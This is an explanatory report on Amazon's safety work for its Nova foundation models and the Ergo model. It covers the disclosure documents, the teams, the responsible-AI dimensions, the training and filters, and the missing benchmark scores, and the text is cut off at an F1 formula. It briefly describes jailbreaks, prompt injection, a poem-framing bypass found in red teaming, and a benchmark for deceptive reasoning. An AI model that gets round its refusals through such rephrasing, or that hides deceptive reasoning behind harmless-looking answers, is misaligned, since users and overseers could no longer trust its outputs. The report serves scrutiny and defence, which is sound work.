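# How Amazon Organizes and Discloses Safety Work on Its Nova Models

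## The Nova models and the documents that describe their safety

Amazon Nova is a family of foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains once on broad data and customers then use for many purposes. Amazon builds the models itself and has sold them since December 2024 through Amazon Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers send prompts to Bedrock over the internet and pay by the amount of text they send and receive. Most Nova models take text, images or video as input and produce text; others produce images, video clips or speech. Bedrock also offers competing models from other companies, including Anthropic and Meta.

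AWS's product page for the family, *Amazon Nova Foundation Models*, reported over 50,000 customers in late November 2026. The figure is AWS's own, and AWS does not define "customer." Named users include the security firm Trellix, which automates threat investigation with Nova 2; Siemens, which runs enterprise search on it; and the PGA Tour, which uses it to cover golf tournaments shot by shot. Some companies train their own variants through Nova Forge, a service that lets them mix their data into Nova's training. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) listed Booking.com, Reddit and Sony among the service's early users.

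These buyers cannot inspect the model they rent, because Amazon does not release Nova's weights (the numbers that training produces). They also should not count on Amazon to notice when an application goes wrong, because Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts, according to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). They therefore depend heavily on what Amazon has written about Nova's tests, intended uses and known faults. This information matters most to customers who want looser safeguards, since they would want to know what the model does without a control before turning it down. AWS lets approved customers adjust the content controls for work such as cybersecurity or evidence review, but it keeps fixed controls that protect children and privacy.

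Regulators have other concerns, chiefly whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether the company ran the promised tests before selling the model. Amazon made its promises in the Frontier Model Safety Framework, a February 2025 policy, and AWS now advertises Nova as built on the Framework's principles. Outsiders can check that claim only against the documents Amazon publishes.

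### Releases from December 2024 to December 2026

Amazon released the first five models together at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference. It released the next three one at a time during 2025 and four Nova 2 models on 2 December 2025. AWS calls a model generally available when any AWS customer can use it; a preview is open to fewer people. AWS's documentation page *Nova 2 Lite* gives 2 December 2025 as that model's launch date and lists it as pay-per-use with no commitment, which amounts to general availability. At the launch, The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* reported test results that labeled Nova 2 Pro "Preview". Nova Premier's date is the least certain in the table because it comes from labindex, an unofficial index of AI laboratories.

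| Date | Model | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Nova Micro | Text in, text out | Released |
| December 2024 | Nova Lite, Nova Pro | Text, images, documents and video in, text out | Released |
| December 2024 | Nova Canvas | Generates and edits images | Released |
| December 2024 | Nova Reel | Generates six-second videos | Released |
| April 2025 | Nova Premier | The first generation's flagship | Released |
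| 2025, by October | Nova Sonic | Speech | Released |
| 2025 | Nova Act | Carries out tasks in a web browser | Unveiled for developers; offered as a service from December 2025 |
| 2 December 2025 | Nova 2 Lite | Text, images and video in, text out, with adjustable reasoning | General availability |
| 2 December 2025 | Nova 2 Sonic | Speech in, speech out | Released |
| 2 December 2025 | Nova 2 Pro | As Nova 2 Lite, plus audio input; the most capable Nova | Preview |
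| 2 December 2025 | Nova 2 Omni | Text, images, video and audio in, text and images out | Announced |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo (outside the Nova family) | Text in, text out; coding and agents | Released, with downloadable weights |

The Nova models' names are a poor guide to their ability. In the Nova 2 technical report, Amazon compared the cheap Nova 2 Lite with Nova Premier, the flagship from some months earlier. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Nova 2 Lite scored 91.0% and Premier 17.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nova 2 Lite scored 79.6% and Premier 56.9%. Amazon put Nova 2 Lite's cost at a seventh of Premier's. So Premier's passing a test for dangerous abilities in the spring was not enough to clear a "Lite" model in December.

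The same report lists the rival models Amazon considers comparable, which helps in judging its safety documents against other companies'. For Nova 2 Lite they are Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Nova 2 Pro they are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Amazon's claim that Nova 2 Pro matches or exceeds its listed rivals is generous. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Amazon reports 61.5% for Nova 2 Pro, or 70.0% with extra computation and Amazon's own tooling, against 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% for GPT-5.1. Nova 2 Pro did lead on a simulated telecom help desk, with 92.7% against 87.1% for the next best model. The Decoder placed it near the top group but behind the leaders.

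### The wind-down of Nova and the arrival of Ergo

On 28 July 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun to deprecate most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, marking them for eventual retirement. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, the news came days after job cuts in Amazon's artificial general intelligence group. A spokesperson told Reuters that Amazon would keep supporting "the Nova models our customers rely on today" while it invested in the next generation. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that staff call the new status KTLO, for "keep the lights on", meaning that existing customers keep their support but the models are no longer a development priority.

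In late November 2026, AWS was still promoting Nova 2 Lite, a newer speech model called Nova 2.5 Sonic, and Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which converts text, images and sound into numerical form for search. Customers may keep running the deprecated models for some time, so the safety documents for those models are still relevant.

The money and people went to a new group, Frontier Model Research, led by the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel, as part of a wider reorganization of Amazon's AI teams. Amazon released the group's first product, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) quotes Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president who oversees this work, conceding at the launch that Amazon "did go quiet for a little while". He said the company had needed the time to retool.

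Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it consists of many smaller networks and activates only some of them for each piece of text. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at any one time. Amazon built it for software engineering and for long tasks that it carries out without step-by-step guidance. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of the problems in an internal software engineering test. It outscored every other open-weight model in the comparison and the previous generation of closed models, such as GPT-5.5 (55.3%), but scored below GPT-6 Astra (80.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3%).

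For safety purposes, Ergo differs from Nova in having open weights, which anyone can download. The licence permits users to run, modify and redistribute the model, including in commercial products, subject to an acceptable use policy. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* notes that Amazon has released neither the training data nor the code, and that companies that sell access to AI models need a separate agreement if their group earns more than $20 million a year. People who run Ergo on their own machines can retrain it, and they run it without any filter operated by Amazon, whereas Amazon's filters apply to every call to Nova.

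### How Amazon shapes a model's behavior

Understanding the safety documents requires some knowledge of how developers shape a model's behavior. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. In the first Nova technical report, Amazon (2025) describes a collection in over 200 languages that includes licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, including harmful text.

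In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, Amazon trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, adjusting its weights until it tends to respond in the same way. For safety, a pair might be a request for a dangerous recipe and a refusal.

Then the model learns from human preferences. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Amazon uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers by predicting which one a person would prefer. Amazon names two methods for using the preferences. In Proximal Policy Optimization, Nova writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps so that the model does not change too much at once. Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate scoring and trains on the pairs directly. It raises the probability of the preferred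 answer relative to the rejected one, using an earlier copy of the model as the reference point. Either way, the model learns from cases that people judged, so the developer has to test how it treats requests unlike them.

Because training leaves gaps, Amazon adds filters. In the Hiroshima report Amazon sets out what happens when a customer calls Nova Micro, Lite, Pro or Premier:

1. The service receives the prompt.
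2. A filter checks the prompt against Amazon's safety and fairness goals.
3. The service may add material that the customer has asked for, such as passages from a company's files.
4. The model generates an answer.
5. A second filter checks the answer.
6. The service returns what is left.

Such a filter is often a moderation model, a second model that only classifies text or images as acceptable or unacceptable. Amazon's description blurs the distinction between the parts by using the word "model" for the whole chain, including the filters. The distinction matters when reading test results because a refusal by Nova may come from the trained weights or from a filter, and a customer with permission to loosen the filters will want to know which.

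In red teaming, people or automated tools deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that, before release, the developer can find faults that training and filters missed. Amazon reports that its staff, automated tools and outside parties all do this for Nova, and that it brings in specialized firms for testing related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Where Amazon publishes its safety information

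OpenAI and Anthropic usually report the results of a model's safety testing in a system card, a single document released with the model. Amazon spreads comparable material across five kinds of document, written by different people for different readers, so anyone who wants a complete account of one Nova model's safety has to gather it from several places.

The technical report and model card is the longest of the regular documents. Amazon Artificial General Intelligence, the group that built the models, wrote it, and it suits researchers and engineers who are choosing between models. Most of it concerns capability. The first report covers all five original models, and its chapter on responsible AI takes up about four of more than forty pages, according to the table of contents. That chapter describes Amazon's objectives, how it pursues them, evaluation and red teaming. The benchmark chapters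 are careful and include margins of error for many scores, such as Nova Pro's 46.9% on GPQA, plus or minus 4.6 points.

AWS publishes AI Service Cards for customers who are about to build something. Each card describes the intended uses and limitations of one service or model, and the responsible-AI tests run on it. For a buyer, the card is probably the most practical of the five documents because it covers the product as sold, including its filters.

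AWS also uses the name "model card" for a short page in the Bedrock documentation. The page for Nova 2 Lite gives the model's context limit (a million tokens, or word fragments), its knowledge cutoff (October 2025), and the regions of the world where programmers can call it. It lists abuse detection among the supported features and links to the service card for information on the model's development and performance. A procurement officer or an official who asks only whether a model card exists could therefore be told yes on the basis of this page, which mainly gives technical details.

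The Framework report covers only severe risks. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets critical capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which Amazon must add safeguards before it deploys a model. The thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and the automation of AI research. A Framework report gives a model's results against these thresholds, so it is well suited to regulators and safety researchers. It may include uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Amazon published one such report on Nova Premier. It says that two outside organizations contributed to the evaluation, with Nemesys Insights working on weapons and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, working on AI research.

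The last document is Amazon's response to a voluntary questionnaire for AI companies under the Hiroshima process, an initiative of the G7 group of large economies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts the questionnaire. Amazon's answers, dated 31 October 2025, concern the Nova models and cover topics from risk identification to governance. Many of them refer the reader back to the Framework, the service cards or the Premier report, which makes the shared questions less useful for comparing companies than they should be. One reply on testing contains the phrase "In this service card", evidently copied from a service card. The questionnaire is a convenient index to Amazon's claims but weak as independent support for them. In its answers, Amazon also states that it updates its technical reports and model cards with each new release, a commitment that outsiders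 can check against release dates.

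## The teams that do Nova's safety work

Amazon does not publish an organization chart for its safety work, so outsiders have to infer its structure from the names on its papers, an article on its research website and its answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire. A team of researchers inside Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) organization appears to have done most of the safety work on Nova. A policy team wrote the rules those researchers used to train and test the models. Reviewers elsewhere in the company checked products against Amazon's general requirements.

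### Amazon Nova Responsible AI

The researchers sign their papers as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI". *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a Framework report with seven authors, carries that name. A second Framework report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026), has eight authors. Each report found the model it evaluated safe to release.

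Five people signed both, which suggests a fairly stable core. By 2026, the signers were not only research scientists. The newcomers included Claire O'Brien Rajkumar, who leads the policy team, and Spyros Matsoukas, whom the Premier report had thanked for feedback.

A third paper, *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes work on the Nova 2 models with Chatterbox Labs, a company that sells testing software. Two of its authors are from Amazon and two are from Chatterbox Labs. Rahul Gupta is the only person who is an author on all three papers.

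Gupta is a senior science manager and the responsible-AI lead for the AGI organization, according to Amazon's *Building trust into AI*, an undated article built on interviews with staff. He and researchers on his team previously worked on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, where they developed policies and ways to test whether those policies worked. So the group had some practice before Nova existed. Amazon introduces Gupta's colleagues by the part of the work they do:

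| Work | Named staff | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Chentao Ye | Adds data and exercises that teach the model about safety, security and fairness |
| Learning from feedback | Charith Peris, Yao Ma | Reward the model for answers that are helpful and follow Amazon's policies |
| Evaluation | Jwala Dhamala | Builds sets of prompts meant to break the model, and checks for needless refusals |
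| Severe risks | Tong Wang | Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Policy and product | Claire O'Brien Rajkumar | Writes the rules for each model and oversees red teaming |

The people who train Nova to behave safely work alongside the people who test whether it does, under the same responsible-AI lead, who also signs the public reports. The practical advantage is that researchers who know a model well can find its faults early and fix them during training, which an outside examiner who arrives a week before launch cannot do. The obvious weakness is that a team that has spent months on a model's safety has reason to hope for a good result.

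Amazon's main answer to this problem is outside review, which the two Framework reports include for weapons and for AI research. For cyberattacks, however, Krishna and colleagues write that Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams ran the tests of Nova Premier that involved people and concluded that the model met the requirement. Those teams may well be independent of the AGI organization, but they work for the same company.

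The Chatterbox paper describes a separation between testing and training. Amazon ran Chatterbox's software on each major checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model). A testing team went through the results with Chatterbox, then gave the technical leads on the training side a high-level summary. Chatterbox withheld the test prompts from Amazon's team so that the trainers could not fix the model's responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

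It is hard to know how much weight to give this account, though. Dupuy and colleagues posted an unfinished text. Several sentences break off, and the findings still contain a note asking for a supporting data point. Half of the authors also work for the company whose product the paper praises. The paper is reasonable evidence of how information moved between the teams, but poor evidence that the method made Nova safer.

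### Where safety review enters the product process

Amazon calls its product design process "working backwards." Before a product exists, the team drafts its press release and the questions customers are likely to ask, then works out what it would need to build. Responsible-AI review starts at this early stage.

O'Brien Rajkumar gives the example of an image generator. The product team explains what it wants to launch, and her team considers what harm it might do under each of Amazon's eight responsible-AI headings. The list might include deepfakes, disturbing pictures and a tendency to draw every doctor as a white man. Her team turns the list into rules about what the model may produce, which she calls "backward-working guidelines". Those rules shape later decisions, including where to get data, since relying on a single photo supplier whose pictures show only white male doctors would build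 that bias into the model.

For text models, people rank answers partly by whether they follow policy, and these rankings train the reward model. Sometimes a separate language model scores each answer against a written rubric instead. The evaluators, too, work closely with the policy team, and they look for prompts that lead the model to break its rules.

Much therefore depends on the rules. If the policy team fails to foresee a harm, the trainers have no reason to train against it and the evaluators may not think to look for it. As partial protection against this, the policy team reviews samples of output by hand, and the evaluators collect new problems from social media and outside security partners. O'Brien Rajkumar also says the rules change with regulation and public attitudes.

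They also change with customers' wishes. Her team bans the generation of malware, for instance, but makes exceptions for customers who use a model to test their own security. Working groups of legal, public-policy, product, security and responsible-AI staff take part in these decisions. Amazon does not describe how the groups settle disagreements, such as when a product manager wants an exception and a security specialist opposes it. Knowing this would help most in judging how much influence the safety staff have.

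AWS's service cards describe two later checks by specialists in responsible-AI science and data, who advise on a product's design and assess what the product team has built. The cards do not identify these specialists, and it is unclear how much they overlap with Gupta's researchers.

### Reviewers elsewhere in the company

A central Responsible AI Governance team sits above the individual products. In its Hiroshima answers, Amazon describes this team as the anchor of its risk management, working with responsible-AI teams across the company. Those teams write requirements for the "builder teams" that make products and assess the builder teams' progress against the requirements and the eight headings. Amazon names no one in the governance team and does not say in those answers what happens when a builder team falls short.

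AWS's own responsible-AI staff prepare the service cards. Unlike the Nova researchers, they describe a product that customers are about to build on, often alongside services that use no Nova model. The cards don't name their authors, so a customer with a question about one can only ask AWS, whereas a Framework report shows who ran the study behind a test result.

Both the product side and the specialists contribute to red teaming. Amazon's in-house red teamers are data analysts and subject experts, and Amazon reports that its wider network, which includes outsiders, has people with deep knowledge of the severe risks. O'Brien Rajkumar's team manages the red teaming. Once a model is on sale, AWS's Trust & Safety and Fraud teams take over part of the safety work. They look for abuse across the whole cloud using automated monitoring, human checks and reports from outsiders, and they can block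 or remove the people responsible.

### Changes of leadership

Rohit Prasad, who built the AGI organization and had led it since 2023, left at the end of 2025, while the Nova 2 models were reaching customers. By then Amazon had put its AGI work under Peter DeSantis, whom The Spokesman-Review calls a "cloud veteran". Other senior AGI executives left over the following months.

A year later DeSantis was responsible for "foundational AI, custom silicon and quantum computing" at AWS, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Putting one executive in charge of both the models and the chips they run on may speed up decisions, but it also means that safety staff compete for his attention with two other large and expensive projects. Amazon has not said how many levels of management separate him from the safety staff.

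The job cuts of July 2026 came closer to the people who do Nova's safety work. A spokesperson attributed the cuts to a sharper focus on what matters most to customers. Neither The Spokesman-Review nor The Decoder reports whether anyone in responsible AI lost a job, and the public record doesn't establish it either. The interviews in *Building trust into AI* can't show who remained after July because the article is undated.

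Amazon also closed its AGI Lab, which it had founded in 2024 after acquiring the start-up Adept, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting. In its Hiroshima answers of late 2025, Amazon had named the lab and a competition for university students as ways of speeding up its research on AI safety. The closure made that description out of date in less than a year. The lab may have done little safety research in practice, or its researchers may have continued their work elsewhere in the company.

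Pieter Abbeel, whose Frontier Model Research group gained the resources that Nova lost, had joined Amazon through its deal for the robotics start-up Covariant. In mid-September, Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) still described Amazon as developing models both through AWS and in a unit devoted to AGI. Gupta's team may therefore have stayed in the AGI unit even though most of the models it had worked on no longer had a place there.

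### Who does the safety work on Ergo

Amazon has not disclosed who does the safety work for Abbeel's group. The launch announcement credits Frontier Model Research as a group, with no individual authors, and Amazon publishes the weights under the same name on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Abbeel's group may have its own safety researchers, or it may have borrowed Gupta's or relied on the central governance team and outside firms. It seems most likely to have borrowed Gupta's, though this is a guess. Gupta's team had already run two rounds of Framework tests, and a new group in a hurry would have had little reason to start again.

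In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues promised to publish safety reports on later models "in the Nova family" as Amazon made them generally available. Ergo is outside that family, so the promise does not strictly cover it. Krishna and colleagues also write that the Framework requires a risk assessment of every release before deployment. That requirement should apply to Ergo whoever built it, so someone at Amazon ought to have done the tests.

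Some of the Nova team's methods will not work for Ergo. Wang's group, for example, has been exploring ways to give vetted scientists access to restricted information under "heavy monitoring", but Amazon cannot monitor a downloaded copy of Ergo, or recall one if a later test finds a dangerous ability. The safety work done before release therefore matters more for Ergo than it did for any Nova model, which makes the silence about who did it harder to excuse.

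### What Amazon and its rivals disclose about their teams

Amazon says it has built over 70 responsible-AI tools, funded or published more than 500 research papers and given employees tens of thousands of hours of training. These totals don't show how many people worked on Nova's safety. The article and the three papers together name fifteen employees, but that count spans different dates and leaves out anyone who never signed a paper or gave an interview.

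In its Hiroshima answers, Amazon reports giving £5 million to a research project on AI alignment led by the UK's AI Security Institute and $5 million in computing credits to an American consortium on AI safety, but it lists no budget there for its own safety staff. Gupta's title places him in the AGI organization, but the sources do not show whom he reports to. O'Brien Rajkumar's place is even less clear. She describes partnering with the science team as if hers were separate, but she signed the 2026 report as a member of Amazon Nova Responsible AI.

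The largest gap concerns the power to stop a release. The Framework governs what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but neither report says whether its authors could have held a model back themselves. They had some influence, since Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring after outside testers raised a concern about Nova 2 Lite. But improving a filter is much less disruptive than missing a launch date, so this is weak evidence that they could have stopped a release.

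OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published more than Amazon about the people and committees that oversee safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, describes a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and advises the company's leaders. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that a committee of its board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release over safety concerns. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees its equivalent policy, and in October 2024 it named its co-founder Jared Kaplan to the post. In April 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, described an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg and an older council that reviews its research and products.

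Amazon does better than OpenAI and Anthropic at disclosing authorship. Its Framework reports name the people who wrote them, while the other two companies often issue system cards under the company's name alone.

An announced structure doesn't guarantee much either. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and dissolved it within a year. But journalists and former employees could hold OpenAI to that promise because it had specified the team and its resources. Amazon has made no comparable promise about the Nova team, so it could halve the team without contradicting anything it has published.

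## The eight responsible-AI dimensions and how they are applied

Amazon organizes its work on Nova's behavior into eight categories it calls responsible-AI dimensions. They cover accuracy, privacy and documentation as well as safety in the everyday sense. The first Nova technical report defines each dimension in one line. The table pairs these definitions with questions a bank might ask before running a customer-service chatbot on Nova.

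| Dimension | Amazon's definition | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders | Do customers with foreign names get worse answers? |
| Explainability | Understanding and evaluating system outputs | Can staff find out why the chatbot gave an answer? |
| Privacy and security | Appropriately obtaining, using, and protecting data and models | Could one customer extract another's details? |
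| Safety | Preventing harmful system output and misuse | Would the chatbot help someone write a threat? |
| Controllability | Having mechanisms to monitor and steer AI system behavior | Can the bank stop it from recommending shares? |
| Veracity and robustness | Achieving correct system outputs, even with unexpected or adversarial inputs | Does it quote the right interest rate when a customer misspells the account's name? |
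| Governance | Incorporating best practices into the AI supply chain, including providers and deployers | Who at Amazon and at the bank checks the product before launch? |
| Transparency | Enabling stakeholders to make informed choices about their engagement with an AI system | Do customers know that they are talking to a machine? |

Several of these definitions commit Amazon to very little. For example, a company can consider a product's impact on different groups and still sell it unchanged.

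The wording also varies between documents. *Amazon Nova Act*, AWS's service card for its browser agent, defines controllability as steering a system toward its design goals and leaves out monitoring. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, an AWS service card with the same date, includes monitoring. The omission looks like careless editing, but monitoring matters more for Nova Act than for a model that only writes text, because Nova Act submits forms and makes bookings.

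### How the list grew to eight

The list is older than Nova and applies to AWS's AI services generally. When AWS introduced service cards in November 2022, it named six concerns: fairness, explainability, robustness, governance, transparency, and privacy and security. The first cards covered matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing speech. The main worry with such services is that they make mistakes, or make more mistakes for some people than for others.

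By late November 2024, when Amazon's staff consulted the AWS web page cited in the Nova reports, the list had grown to eight dimensions. AWS had added safety and controllability and widened robustness to "veracity and robustness". It probably did so because of the arrival of models that generate open-ended text, which, unlike face-matching systems, can give bomb-making instructions or state falsehoods fluently. AWS (2024) used the longer list that December when it announced service cards for the first five Nova models.

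AWS lists ten concerns instead of eight dimensions in the advice to customers near the end of its service cards, because it separates privacy from security and veracity from robustness. This distinction matters when looking for evidence, since Amazon can provide evidence for one half of a pair and none for the other.

### From a dimension to a rule

Amazon turns each dimension into detailed design objectives for how the model should behave or how staff should handle its data, because a phrase like "preventing harmful system output" is too vague to train a model on. It draws on laws, voluntary agreements and its commitments to customers to write these objectives. Amazon says "a number of stakeholders" then review the objectives internally, but it does not identify them. It expects to revise the objectives as it takes part in industry and government forums, and it started a partnership with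 METR to improve those for controllability.

The Nova reports do not list the objectives, so an outsider cannot compare the model's behavior with the rules it is supposed to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec. Amazon's nearest public equivalent is the AWS Acceptable Use Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with AWS services. AWS's *Responsible use* page in the Nova user guide describes the goal as aligning the models with that policy. But a policy for customers leaves much about a model's behavior unspecified. For example, a rule against fraud does not determine how Nova should respond to a novelist who wants help writing a convincing con artist.

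Five of the eight dimensions concern the model's behavior: safety, fairness, controllability, privacy and security, and veracity and robustness. Amazon trains Nova to meet the objectives for these five. It pursues explainability through research, governance through its product process, and transparency mainly through documents but also through an invisible watermark on generated images and video.

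### Safety, step by step

In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS gives "tell me how to make a bomb" as an example of a prompt that the system will refuse. The refusal depends on work at every stage, and tracing the request through those stages shows how a dimension affects the system's behavior.

AWS's stated design objective is a model that avoids content likely to cause physical or emotional harm, harass people, or encourage harm to them, with particular attention to children. A bomb recipe is clearly such content. It is harder to decide about related requests, such as a student's question about the Gunpowder Plot or a demolition engineer's question about charges. Amazon's public documents do not show where it draws the line.

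Amazon also curates the pretraining data. To protect privacy, it removes or disguises some kinds of personal information where feasible. It gives no comparable detail for safety, so it is unclear whether it removes, for example, instructions for making explosives. This matters because a model cannot easily repeat instructions it never learned, whereas someone may find a way to extract them from a model that learned them and was then trained to refuse.

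In supervised fine-tuning, Amazon adds demonstrations of responsible behavior, such as refusing the bomb request. Some have several turns, presumably because a user may ask about fertilizer first and detonators later. The demonstrations are in multiple languages because a model trained to refuse in English may comply in another. The reports don't give the number of demonstrations or name the languages.

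Training Nova to refuse too often would make it less useful. If every mention of explosives in training led to a refusal, for example, Nova would probably also refuse a history student's question about them. Amazon ran studies of helpfulness and harmfulness to decide the mix of material in its fine-tuning data. It has not published the results, which would show what trade-off it accepted between the two.

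Amazon then trains the model on human preferences, using a separate reward model for responsible AI. People tend to prefer complete, clear answers, so a reward model trained on general preferences might give a high score to complete, clear instructions for making a bomb. A second reward model that scores only responsible behavior can counter this by giving such an answer a low score. It also lets the developer adjust the balance without retraining the first reward model. The result depends heavily on the weight given to each score, which Amazon does not disclose.

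Amazon uses the failures it finds in testing to train Nova further. For example, if Nova refuses a direct request for a harmful recipe but provides it when a user asks for it as a poem, Amazon collects examples with a similar meaning and includes them in the next rounds of fine-tuning and preference learning. Red teaming finds many of these failures because, as Amazon explains, fixed benchmarks mostly test requests whose purpose is obvious.

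### Moderation while the model is running

Once Nova is on sale, a request for a bomb recipe goes through the input filter before it reaches the model. The filter checks for malicious, insecure or illegal material. It also checks for jailbreaks, in which the user words a request to get around the model's training, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, hoping the model will follow them. If the input filter misses the request and Nova answers it, only the output filter can still block the recipe. When the system blocks something, the customer gets a message saying the system cannot respond.

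Amazon's main argument for filters is speed, since it can adjust a filter much sooner than it can retrain Nova when a new jailbreak spreads. In its Hiroshima answers, Amazon treats filters and training data as its two primary means of controlling the models' behavior. The filters it tunes include ones for privacy and profanity.

Amazon handles child sexual abuse material separately. Detection is fully automated: Bedrock either compares the digital fingerprints of images that users submit with those of known material or runs a classifier on the images. If it finds apparent abuse material, it blocks the request and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

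Nova 2 Lite supports over 200 languages, but customers could easily miss that AWS intends the guardrails for only the fifteen in which it has optimized the model, which exclude Polish and Swedish. AWS advises customers who use other languages to check the answers carefully. This leaves the checking to companies that may have chosen Nova partly for its range of languages.

### What Nova 2 changed

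The responsible-AI chapter of the Nova 2 report describes an approach "similar to our previous model launches". Amazon revised the design objectives with advice from subject experts, but most of the changes it describes are in testing. Nova 2 Lite, Pro and Omni can reason at length before answering, so Amazon tested them with reasoning on and off. This was a sensible addition, because a model that learned to refuse in short exchanges may not refuse after several pages of reasoning.

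Amazon also worked with partners on two new research tools. D-REX is a benchmark for detecting deceptive reasoning, where a model's answer looks innocent but the reasoning behind it does not. QRLLM is a method for certifying the risk that a multi-turn conversation will end in a catastrophic answer. Amazon reports "strong performance" by the Nova models in its evaluations but gives no scores for D-REX or QRLLM.

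Amazon may have narrowed the range of prompts it wants Nova models to reject. In the technical report on Nova Premier, Amazon (2025) wrote that its tests ensured consistent rejection of "unsafe or ambiguous" prompts, but the Nova 2 report mentions only unsafe ones. If the change was deliberate, it is an improvement, because a model that rejects every ambiguous prompt would frustrate customers.

### How customers can adjust the controls

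Some customers need a model that can handle unpleasant material, such as the threats and slurs a company has to process when it moderates a social network. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), customers with an approved business use can adjust the controls for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. AWS introduced the option on 21 October 2025 for Nova Lite and Nova Pro, in its Northern Virginia region only.

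The notice does not say whether the settings change the filters, the model's own responses, or both, and it gives no test results for the loosened settings. A customer who turns down the safety controls should therefore assume that any published score for the standard service overstates the safety of their own setup.

Nova Forge lets customers go further by training a model on their own data, which changes its weights. AWS launched it with a toolkit for configuring a model's safety and moderation settings. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS acknowledges that customization can affect safety and fairness. The card describes a "robust adaptation method" meant to keep those changes small, but doesn't measure how well it works. It also warns that some of its content does not apply to models customized through SageMaker AI, AWS's service for training models. Customers who customize Nova 2 Lite are responsible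 for testing the result and adding suitable guardrails.

This division of responsibility is partly reasonable, since AWS cannot test a model that a customer has not built. But AWS could customize Nova 2 Lite on a few ordinary business datasets, repeat its own safety tests and publish how the results changed. That would give customers some idea, before they customize the model, of how much protection to expect.

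### Benchmarks without scores

A skeptical reader of the December 2024 report could fairly complain that its responsible-AI chapter describes a process and leaves out the results. Amazon names three public benchmarks there:

- BOLD gives a model the openings of passages about people of different professions, genders, races, religions and political views. Researchers then compare the tone of what it writes about each group.
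- RealToxicityPrompts uses sentence openings from the web to see how often a model continues them with abusive language.
- MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with images, because a model that refuses a written request may answer when a picture carries part of it.

Amazon gives no score on any of them, although the same report has pages of capability scores. The omission is especially odd for BOLD, because Jwala Dhamala and Rahul Gupta helped create it and later worked on Nova's safety. Amazon therefore had people who knew how to run the test and interpret it.

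The next two reports, on Nova Premier and Nova 2, also cited public benchmarks without giving scores on them. For Nova Premier, Amazon named BOLD, StrongReject and a non-toxic portion of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. StrongReject measures whether a jailbroken model gives answers that would help an attacker. Pieter Abbeel, who now heads Frontier Model Research, is one of its creators.

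Amazon could offer a partial defense, since older public benchmarks become less informative each year as models improve and test questions leak into training data. RealToxicityPrompts in particular is better suited to models that continue a text than to assistants that answer questions. Amazon also built private test sets for each dimension and kept updating them, partly to keep Nova from getting good at the tests without becoming safer.

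None of this explains the missing numbers, because Amazon can report a score on a private test without revealing the prompts. It also reports capability scores on older public benchmarks such as MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. Constantly updating a test does make scores harder to compare between models, since the same score on a harder test means an improvement and only Amazon knows how much harder the test got.

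The responsible-AI chapter of the Nova 2 report does contain one table of scores, but for a different skill. Amazon tested how well the models classify other people's text as acceptable or unacceptable. It reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved flagging) and recall (the share of bad items that the model caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

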